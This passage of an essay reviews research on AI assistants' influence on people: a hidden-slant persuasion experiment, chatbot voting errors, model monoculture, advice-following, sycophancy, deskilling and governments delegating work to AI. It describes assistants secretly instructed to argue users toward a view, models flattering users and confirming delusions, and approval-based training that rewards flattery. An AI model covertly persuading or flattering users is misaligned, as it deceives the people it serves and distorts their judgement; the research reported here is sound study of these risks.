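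Velez and colleagues built an assistant with web search, voice and image tools, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People who already had an assistant could import a summary of the information it had about them. After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. One group kept the ordinary assistant for another eight weeks. The second got an assistant secretly instructed to argue against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It was told to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The third group used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

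Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it comes up easily in talk about jobs or money. Even so, eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.49. The larger shift is about 12% of the scale's full range, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found in Britain. Velez and colleagues also asked people whether they would support a payment of $1,500 a month. The hidden arguments moved 1 person in 100 on this question, and the open conversation moved 21. The effect of the hidden arguments could be zero, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points.

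To change someone's mind, a message has to reach them and then convince them, steps that *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) calls "receive" and "accept". The hidden campaign failed at both. After five weeks only a third of its targets had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page. By the end 40% had never seen a mention. The rest usually saw about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose interests gave the assistant more openings to raise the subject received over twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

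Compared with people who had the ordinary assistant, these users were also slightly more likely to call theirs biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that told its assistant to argue more often or more forcefully might persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch. This trade-off is the main reason the experiment weakens fears of hidden influence. It doesn't constrain someone who argues openly, because they have nothing to conceal and can use all the facts and words that make a chatbot persuasive.

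A smaller test in the same project suggests that hidden influence might still work when people have come to talk about the subject. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions either to present it favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. That is about half the effect of the open conversation on basic income (0.36) and five times the effect of the eight-week campaign (0.034), whose slant was also hidden. Over half of the shift in opinions about social media remained three weeks later.

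A hidden slant is therefore more dangerous when people have asked about the subject themselves. A minister who asks her assistant whether to investigate its maker, for example, will read the whole reply. The secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe would influence people through such replies, so the failure of the hidden campaign for or against basic income is weak evidence about whether they would succeed.

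The experiment also tested a mild version of Altman's fear. Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions and did not train it to persuade. The users had talked to it for a month, not for years, and they knew the study might expose them to persuasion. Other features made persuasion easier than usual, since the researchers paid users to talk to the assistant often and picked a subject on which people readily change their minds. The researchers would expect an even smaller effect on abortion or immigration.

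### Why persuasion is hard to find outside experiments

If AI can outargue world champions, its effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to AI, yet he finds no evidence that it persuades people outside studies. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because a successful campaign of private conversations leaves few public traces. But the gap between study results and real-world evidence is also what one would expect if persuasive conversations with AI are powerful but rare.

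Conversations with assistants about elections seem to be rare. Velez and colleagues cite a count by Anthropic from the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the American midterm elections. About 6% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues, about 0.5% touched on elections or voting, and one in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote. The psychologist David Rand, who has worked on several of these experiments, notes in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them.

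These numbers could rise without any deception. Campaigns have reportedly begun using AI for two-way text conversations with voters, and people who trust an assistant with their taxes may start asking it about candidates. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceit. By this distinction, openly persuasive assistants would be persuading rather than manipulating as long as their claims were true. They could still shift power to the companies that decide which positions an assistant will argue for.

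### From opinions to votes

Suppose one assistant serves a fifth of a country's voters, and its owner secretly uses it to promote one side in a referendum. If support for that side rises by 1 percentage point among users, as in the basic-income experiment, it rises by 0.2 points among all voters. The other side loses the same amount, so the gap between them changes by 0.4 points.

A change of 0.4 points would rarely matter, since most elections have much wider margins. But it would have reversed Donald Trump's 2016 win in Michigan or Joe Biden's 2020 win in Georgia, each of which was by about 0.2 points. Velez and colleagues warn that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

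The calculation probably overstates the owner's gain. The experimental assistant argued against each person's existing opinion, but about half of the users would already support the side an owner promotes. Only the other half could be converted, so the gain is closer to 0.1 points and the gap changes by 0.2, which is about the size of those two margins. The owner's opponents may also have their own assistant.

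Open conversations would need to reach far fewer people to have the same effect. If one voter in a hundred had a conversation that changed opinions as much as the open one on basic income, support would also rise by about 0.2 points (0.01 × 21). The number of voters who discuss politics with assistants is therefore a greater concern for elections than subtle hints in answers about recipes.

All of this assumes that people vote according to their changed opinions, and often they don't. A woman may come to support basic income and still vote for a party that opposes it, because she cares more about schools or has always voted for that party. Her new opinion may also have faded by election day. Support for candidates seems harder to shift than opinions on unfamiliar policies. In American trials published by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature* in 2025, a conversation of about six minutes moved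 support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. That is still more than advertisements usually achieve. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that chatbots outperformed standard campaign advertisements, in two experiments with 19,145 people. But these were surveys too, and no experiment has yet measured how many real votes a chatbot changes.

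### What people learn from assistants

An assistant can mislead people without trying to persuade them. How much that matters for public life depends partly on how many people get their news from assistants. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on surveys in dozens of countries, found that 10% do so each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. It is highest among people who already follow the news closely, who probably have other sources to compare.

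Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from AI, compared with 17% of non-users. In the 27 countries where the institute asked about it, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they often or always clicked through to the original article. If those answers are honest, more than half of users don't often check the original. About a third of users also ask the chatbot how reliable a news source is, so it affects which sources they believe as well as what they read.

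The broadest test of how assistants answer questions about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Working in 14 languages, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about current affairs and judged more than 3,000 answers. Almost half had at least one significant problem. A third had serious faults in their sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, and a fifth had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, according to EBU's press release.

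The test is more than a year old, and the companies have since replaced the models. The headline figure also combines very different faults. Crediting the wrong broadcaster for correct facts matters a good deal to the broadcaster but less to the reader, so the fifth of answers with major inaccuracies is a better measure of how often assistants mislead people.

#### Answers about voting

Voting rules make a good test because the answers are definite and a mistake can keep someone from voting. Before the midterms of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven AI services. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that the study had collected 151,872 answers on 63 contested races by late October. NPR then published the October results alongside its own test, in which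 four of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when pressed. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day.

Accuracy depended more on the assistant than on the question. Claude gave wrong answers about voting one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Anthropic told NPR that part of the test used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website.

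An earlier test found a similar overall rate. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models questions about ten states in June and found that 12% of answers in English could seriously mislead a voter. Meta's assistant twice gave the wrong date for election day. The researchers chose states with recent changes to election rules or disputes over them, so the national rate is probably lower. The models did much better on loaded questions, such as those about rigged voting machines. They usually rejected the false claim, and none endorsed such claims more than 4% of the time.

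Wrong voting information can affect an election without changing anybody's mind. If the mistakes affect both parties' supporters equally, they will mostly cancel out in the result, though each person who misses a deadline still loses a vote. But they don't affect everyone equally. De la Fuente and colleagues judged 71% of the English answers accurate and complete, compared with only 55% of the Spanish ones.

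Error rates alone also don't show whether people end up knowing less, because they might have found worse answers elsewhere. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues found that people who talked with a chatbot about political issues learned as much as people who searched the web. So assistants may do little overall harm to what most voters know about most subjects. But an assistant often gives a single answer, whereas a web search shows several sources that may disagree.

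### When everyone asks the same adviser

Errors become more serious when many people rely on the same model, because they all share its errors. Researchers call this monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every farm has planted the same variety.

Suppose eleven councillors must decide whether an old bridge is safe. Each consults a different engineer, every engineer is wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The councillors vote as their engineers advise, so the council is wrong only when at least six engineers are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. If all eleven councillors instead ask one assistant that is also wrong 10% of the time, they all vote the same way and the council is wrong 10% of the time. The council then makes over 300 times as many mistakes, even though each councillor's adviser is as accurate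 as before.

The councillors are also less likely to discover a mistake when they all rely on one assistant, because their vote is unanimous whether or not the bridge is safe. Among eleven engineers, one or two will usually disagree, and somebody will ask why.

Real engineers are less independent than this, since they study the same textbooks and follow the same fashions. If a shared textbook misleads all eleven about one bridge in a hundred, the council will be wrong at least 1% of the time, and it would do better to rely on an assistant that is wrong 0.5% of the time. A shared adviser can therefore be worth having, but only if it is much more accurate than the individual advisers it replaces.

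Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in "Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" (2021) that competition can lead people to rely on the same algorithm even when this harms them as a group. In their model, two firms hire from the same applicants. Each can have its own staff rank them or use a program that is more accurate and available to both. Each firm may do better with the program whatever the other does, in which case both adopt it. Yet under some conditions the two firms together end up with worse employees than if both had relied on their staff. When the program underrates a good applicant, it does so at both firms, whereas the second firm's staff might have spotted her. The result is mathematical and doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

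Using several assistants helps only as far as they differ. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave language models thousands of open-ended requests from real users and found that different companies' models often produced strikingly similar answers. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, nearly all the answers compared time to a river or a weaver, and most used the river. This is evidence that models may offer the same few options and overlook the same others, though not that they share factual errors, since a metaphor can't be wrong. The mayor who had to close a library might ask three assistants and still never hear about keeping both branches open on shorter hours.

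Monoculture would also change the effects of persuasion. Thousands of human campaigners pull voters in different directions, so much of their influence cancels out. A slant in a widely used assistant pulls all its users the same way, and the assistant's owner can introduce one within days, as the changes to Grok showed. But auditors can ask a single assistant the same questions every week and compare the answers, as Velez and colleagues recommend. Auditors could hardly do this with thousands of campaigners talking to voters in private.

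## Do people follow assistants' advice, and does it serve them?

Fourteen years before he made his case for a handover, Scott Alexander posted the story "The Whispering Earring" under the title *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012). In the story, a magical earring whispers advice whenever its wearer has a decision to make. The advice is always better than what she would have thought of herself, and it serves her own happiness. The earring first advises every wearer to take it off. If she keeps it on, it advises her on major decisions, then also on when to sleep and what to eat for breakfast, and eventually on which muscles to move. Wearers end up rich and much loved, and none of the 274 on record regretted following the advice, but the priests who prepare their bodies for burial find that the thinking parts of their brains have wasted away.

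The story raises the question of whether good advice is harmful if it replaces a person's own judgement. One early commenter didn't care who was living such a successful life, as long as somebody was. Alexander replied by asking whether the commenter would swallow a worm that ate their brain, absorbed their goals and then lived the same life better. A later essay, *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"*, defends the earring on the grounds that anything able to reproduce a person's memories, goals and values must contain a model of her so accurate that it is her in most of the ways that matter. Another commenter thought that having the wearers' brains waste away made the choice too easy, and imagined glasses that make good choices look attractive and bad ones unattractive, so that their wearers would never feel that anyone else was in charge.

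Real assistants are sometimes wrong and rarely suggest that anyone stop using them, and their developers train them partly on what users like. Whether the assistants' advice serves people is therefore partly a factual question.

### How many people follow the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that the UK AI Security Institute ran with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, and 59.5% of the control group said they had followed the suggestions they received.

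People were about as willing to follow high-stakes advice as trivial advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had done what GPT-4o suggested. Giving the model personal details, such as the user's age and answers to a questionnaire, raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Younger people and experienced chatbot users were also more likely to follow it.

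The advice did not make people any happier than a chat about hobbies. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterward than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice reported greater improvement than those who ignored it, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better. The advice may also have helped in ways that a mood questionnaire wouldn't measure, since someone who finally sees a doctor about a mole won't necessarily be happier two weeks later.

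A filter blocked harmful replies before anyone saw them, though only 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received one without it. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people in a crisis or people who consult an assistant every day.

The figure of 75.6% probably overstates how often advice changes behaviour, because people may misremember what they did or say what they think researchers want to hear. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a real donation after discussing it with a chatbot, another person or nobody. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet donations did not differ among the three groups. A chatbot did raise donations to Save the Children in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, but it was trying to persuade people to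 give. People also seem to pay some attention to reasons. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice if it justified the advice badly.

### Advice to doctors

The evidence on doctors reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) is not very reassuring, even though experts should be better than the public at telling good advice from bad. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had it would have done much better by copying its answers. The researchers didn't measure why these doctors failed to benefit, but they may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted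 their first impression.

Radiologists made the opposite mistake, following wrong advice, in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven of them read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. Real products make far fewer errors, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that experts can be misled, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

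Training may not prevent such mistakes. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received advice from a language model. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice given to half of them, and those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. In a further experiment, the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

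GPT-4 dates from 2023, and people may have become better at using such models since then. A later trial, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found that doctors performed modestly better with GPT-4. But many proposals for safe AI rely on a human expert to approve each recommendation. The expert helps only if she rejects bad advice more often than good advice, and these experiments suggest that many experts would struggle to tell the two apart when the advice is hard to check. Checking a diagnosis, for example, may take a doctor as much thought as making one, whereas she can simply look again at a spot that software has marked on an image.

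### Advice that pleases

Users can also get bad advice because an assistant tells them what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also tested models on 2,000 posts from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. The forum can be wrong, and because the posts included only verdicts against the writer, any disagreement with the forum favoured the writer. The broader comparison with people's answers is therefore better evidence that models flatter their users.

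Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives, either with a sycophantic model or with one modified to be less agreeable. On a seven-point scale, the sycophantic model left people about one point more convinced they were right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. It mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain this. Participants still rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to these stated intentions, and the researchers did not observe anyone becoming dependent. According to Stanford (2026), the researchers called sycophancy an urgent safety issue when the study appeared in *Science* in March 2026.

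#### How often conversations go wrong

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of how real conversations with AI can harm users' judgement. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. The researchers had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations that people held with it during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values. For example, someone who cares about a local forest might ask an assistant to write her comment on a plan to clear it, then submit a text that doesn't express her view.

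Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or invented information, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Some users asked what to write to a romantic interest, sent Claude's text word for word and came back for the next message. Others said they were being watched by the government or had been chosen by God, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED".

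These rates mostly measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in about one conversation in 2,100, and that a user had acted against their own values in about one in 5,600. Such users often regretted messages Claude had drafted, and said things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice don't always tell the assistant. The study also covered only single conversations, so it can't show whether the problem affects many people occasionally or a few people constantly.

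#### Why training on approval can favour flattery

Developers commonly train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers human raters will prefer, and then reward the assistant for answers that this model scores highly. Suppose a man asks whether he was right to leave his brother's wedding early. The assistant could tell him he was, or ask how his brother felt. If 55 of 100 raters prefer the first answer, the preference model learns to score agreement slightly higher. An assistant trained to get the highest score may then agree with users almost every time, even though raters only slightly preferred agreement, unless something else in its training counteracts this.

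The raters also judge an answer before anyone knows its results. The man can say whether he liked the advice, but he doesn't yet know how it will affect his relationship with his brother. Sharma and colleagues found this pattern in the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that Claude's users gave. Approval was higher than average in conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm. It was well below average when users had acted on the advice and shown regret, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still believed them.

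OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users excessively. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. But developers can limit the effect. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest neither increased nor reduced potentially harmful answers by much. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, users approved of the less agreeable model only slightly less, which suggests that a company could make its assistant more honest without losing most of its customers. A competitor could still try to attract them with flattery.

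### Losing skills, or never learning them

The earring's wearers lose the ability to think for themselves. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested for a similar effect over about 15 minutes. In the largest experiment, some participants worked on 11 fraction problems with an AI assistant, and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The group that had the assistant solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the other group. It also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could be due to chance. An earlier experiment found a much larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its rules excluded more of the weak participants from the group without AI.

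How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The 61% who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as people who never had an assistant. Participants chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect differences between the people in each group, although the groups had scored about the same on an earlier test.

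People who asked for answers had practised less, and a quarter of an hour is too short to forget fractions, so the experiment is better evidence about learning than about the loss of established skills. Other studies of learners have found similar effects. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study in which Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers an unfamiliar task. Those with AI understood the code less well afterwards and were worse at finding errors in it. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), assistants that withhold direct answers can prevent such losses, but researchers have not yet shown that these assistants leave people better at working alone than if they had never used AI.

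An employer might not notice the problem. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people did better while using AI than they then did without it. A junior analyst in the imaginary ministry of agriculture might therefore have written good reports but learned little about farming.

The evidence that experts lose skills they already have is weaker. The best-known example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths. Doctors working without the software found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the objections that the patients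 in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find, and that the number of growths found per examination didn't fall significantly.

A Norwegian trial then found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, but once it was removed they did no better or worse than before, allowing for differences between patients. With so few doctors, the trial can't rule out a modest loss of skill, but it makes a general loss as large as the Polish one less likely. Both studies concern software that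 marks images, and doctors may respond differently to an assistant that offers a diagnosis.

### Trust in chatbots and in officials

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, regularly surveys people around the world about AI. It reports that in one round, with about 1,058 people in 70 countries, 38% "trust AI to make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives". Half trusted their chatbot "to act in their best interest", and 42.8% used AI for emotional support or personal issues at least once a week.

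The published summaries word the results differently, and the wording can overstate them. The organisation's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* states that 58% of people "trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives". But Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) gives 58% as the share who trust their chatbot to act in their interests, and 28% as the share who trust elected officials to do so. If these are two separate questions, the share who trust their chatbot but not their officials could be anything from 30% to 58%, depending on how many trust both. The organisation's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* says the global public "consistently reported" that AI could make better decisions than their representatives, which is a surprising description if only 38% agreed in one of the surveys. A sample of 1,058 people in 70 countries averages 15 per country, far too few to conclude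 much about any one of them.

People can trust a chatbot to act in their interests without wanting it to govern. Using a chatbot can mean getting help with a cover letter, whereas being governed also means paying taxes and sometimes having requests refused. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people surveyed in Britain and Japan were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but deeply opposed to letting machines make democratic decisions. If people hold both views, AI rule may be more likely to come about through gradual delegation than through a vote.

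### Advice for people who had none

Without an assistant, many people would get no advice. Blumberg (2026) of Stanford's business school writes that in a 2025 survey, more than half of Americans said they had asked AI about their finances, while about 40% had ever worked with a human financial adviser. The advice is mostly sensible: spend less, save more for retirement and invest more in shares. But the recommendations would leave women and people who know little about finance with less wealth, because they write their questions differently and the models respond to that difference. The people with the most to gain from cheap advice may therefore get worse advice than others.

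*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a study that Google's health app offered to 5,960 American adults. People who used an assistant designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment were more likely to say they felt ready and confident about what to ask than people who used an ordinary chatbot. They answered the questions immediately after the conversation, so the study can't show whether their appointments went better.

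A trial in Kenya did follow patients, more than 9,600 of them at 16 clinics. Much of the care there comes from clinical officers, who treat patients without being fully qualified doctors, and some of them had an AI tool built into their record system. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the tool was safe and improved the quality of clinical decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term health. Treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, the medical site ReachMD reports. With so few failures, the tool had little room to reduce them. The benefits might be larger for serious illnesses, or for people who would otherwise get no care, but the trial did not test this.

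### Telling sensible reliance from harmful dependence

How often a person consults an assistant is a poor guide to whether it harms her. A blind woman who has an assistant read all her letters relies on it completely and is freer as a result. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that few people can still find their way by the stars, but those with satellite navigation have lost nothing they need. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge it by their own values or to act on those values. The ministry's analysts lost such a skill, because they could no longer tell whether the assistant's briefings were right.

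The severity of an assistant's mistakes matters as well as their number. The farmer with a field to spray could always follow the more accurate adviser, but that works best only if all mistakes are about equally bad. An assistant that rarely errs could still recommend a fatal dose of medicine, so a user should check every dose, though she can let it choose her recipes. Sensible users would be more careful when more is at stake, but Luettgau and colleagues found no sign that their participants were. Another warning sign is advice that users like at the time and regret later, as with the messages that Claude wrote for people to send to their partners.

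A commenter on Alexander's story proposed wearing the earring only one or two days a week, and taking it off for a month if it ever recommended something for which they could see no plausible reason. The days without it would keep their judgement in practice and show how well they could manage alone. Refusing advice they couldn't understand would protect them from some dangerous mistakes, but they would also miss the best advice of an adviser much wiser than they were. Under the same rule, Altman's imaginary president, who can't really understand ChatGPT-7's recommendations, would have to stop using it for a month after almost every one.

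## What governments have so far handed to AI

Real heads of government already ask chatbots for advice, as does the president in Altman's hypothetical, who can't improve on ChatGPT-7's recommendations. Agencies use AI to draft regulations, judges consult it about the law, and Albania and Kazakhstan have given AI systems formal positions alongside human decision-makers. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders wrote in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security, December 2025) that people won't be fully governed by AI any time soon, but that governments already use it to govern them. All of these governments have kept the right to overrule their AI. They differ in how much the AI does before anyone considers overruling it, which a system's title doesn't reliably indicate.

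### Advice to ministers

Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he quite often asked ChatGPT and its French competitor Le Chat for a second opinion. He wanted to know what others had done, and whether his government should think the complete opposite. Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher at Umeå University, objected, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." Kristersson's spokesman replied that the prime minister shared no sensitive information and treated the answers as a rough guide.

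The chatbots had no official role, Kristersson could ignore them, and parliament could dismiss him. His request for the opposite view also suggests that he had a view of his own to test. But Swedes had never seen the chatbots' advice, so they could hardly judge it when they voted in September 2026. Britons know a little more about how Peter Kyle, a former technology secretary, used ChatGPT, because *New Scientist* obtained his records under freedom-of-information law. The records, which the magazine published in March 2025, show that he asked why small firms were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

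In March 2023 Romania's prime minister, Nicolae Ciucă, introduced an AI called "Ion" to his cabinet as an honorary adviser. Ion was supposed to collect what Romanians wrote on social media and on its own website, group the messages by subject and report to the government on what people wanted. It had no power to adopt policies, and its reports would have overrepresented people who post a lot. Ciucă resigned three months later, and news coverage of Ion soon stopped. Ion had no known effect on any government decision.

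The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious arrangement. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, and of the boards of federal bodies and state companies. It is meant to analyse decisions as ministers discuss them and give technical advice. It has no vote, so ministers can ignore its advice. However, voters can't dismiss those ministers, and because the cabinet meets in private, citizens can't find out how often it follows the advice.

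### Drafting laws and regulations

In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance written by ChatGPT. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked it for a law to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. He revealed ChatGPT's role only after the ordinance was in force, because he feared that his colleagues would otherwise refuse to consider it. They could have rejected the ordinance, but they knew of no special reason to check it.

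AI has since become common in legislatures. Schneier and Sanders report that the French government built its own model to help parliament deal with amendments, and that by the end of 2024 a fifth of the staff of American state legislatures said they used AI and another two-fifths were considering it. Schneier and Sanders worry more about whose wishes end up in the bills than about the software. If legislators' offices use AI mainly to turn the demands of party leaders or interest groups into bills, the legislators hand their power to those leaders and groups. But a legislator whose office uses AI to put her own principles into legal language no longer needs a lobbyist to do it.

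The Emirates want AI to propose changes to the law as well as draft them. In April 2025 the cabinet approved a new office that will combine federal and local laws with court judgments and data on public services. An AI system will track how laws affect people and the economy and regularly suggest amendments. The government expects it to make lawmaking 70% faster. Rony Medaglia of Copenhagen Business School told the *Financial Times* that the government seemed to want to turn AI into "some sort of co-legislator". Ministers and the country's rulers still have to approve each law. The Federal National Council can debate bills but can't block them, so if the rulers' own officials miss an error, there is little else to stop it.

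In the United States, the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting unit that Elon Musk had led, planned to use an AI tool to find rules that the law no longer required. According to documents that the *Washington Post* published in July 2025, the unit hoped to abolish half of some 200,000 federal regulations by January 2026. A housing official told the newspaper that the tool had misread legal text several times. The unit had broken up by November, and the government repealed far fewer regulations than planned by the January deadline.

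ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation, which regulates aircraft, cars and pipelines, planned to have Google's Gemini draft its regulations. The department had already used AI on a draft aviation rule. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing, and the department's top lawyer said he wanted rules that were "good enough".

Officials still have to sign each American regulation. They usually have to publish a draft for comment first, and a court can strike down a rule that the agency can't justify. These safeguards are much stronger than the Emirates', but they take time and expertise. The Department of Transportation had lost more than a hundred lawyers in the year before ProPublica's report. If AI can draft a rule in twenty minutes and a lawyer still needs weeks to check it, a department in a hurry will be tempted to check less.

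### Albania's minister

#### The appointment

Albania launched Diella in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where people request official documents. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025). A conference biography, ebizforum's *Diella*, reports 972,000 interactions by that September and 36,000 new documents with Diella's digital seal. Applying the seal involves little judgement when the person is entitled to the document.

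On September 11, 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as a member of his new cabinet. Tirana Times (2025) reported that it was to oversee all public procurement, meaning everything the state buys from private companies, and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Rama argued that nobody can bribe or threaten a machine. Corruption is a serious problem in Albania, which hopes to join the European Union by 2030.

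Despite the announcement, Diella is not legally a minister. When President Bajram Begaj approved the sixteen-member cabinet a few days later, Diella wasn't on the list. The decree instead made Rama, the prime minister, responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* adds that they must also be mentally competent citizens over the age of 18.

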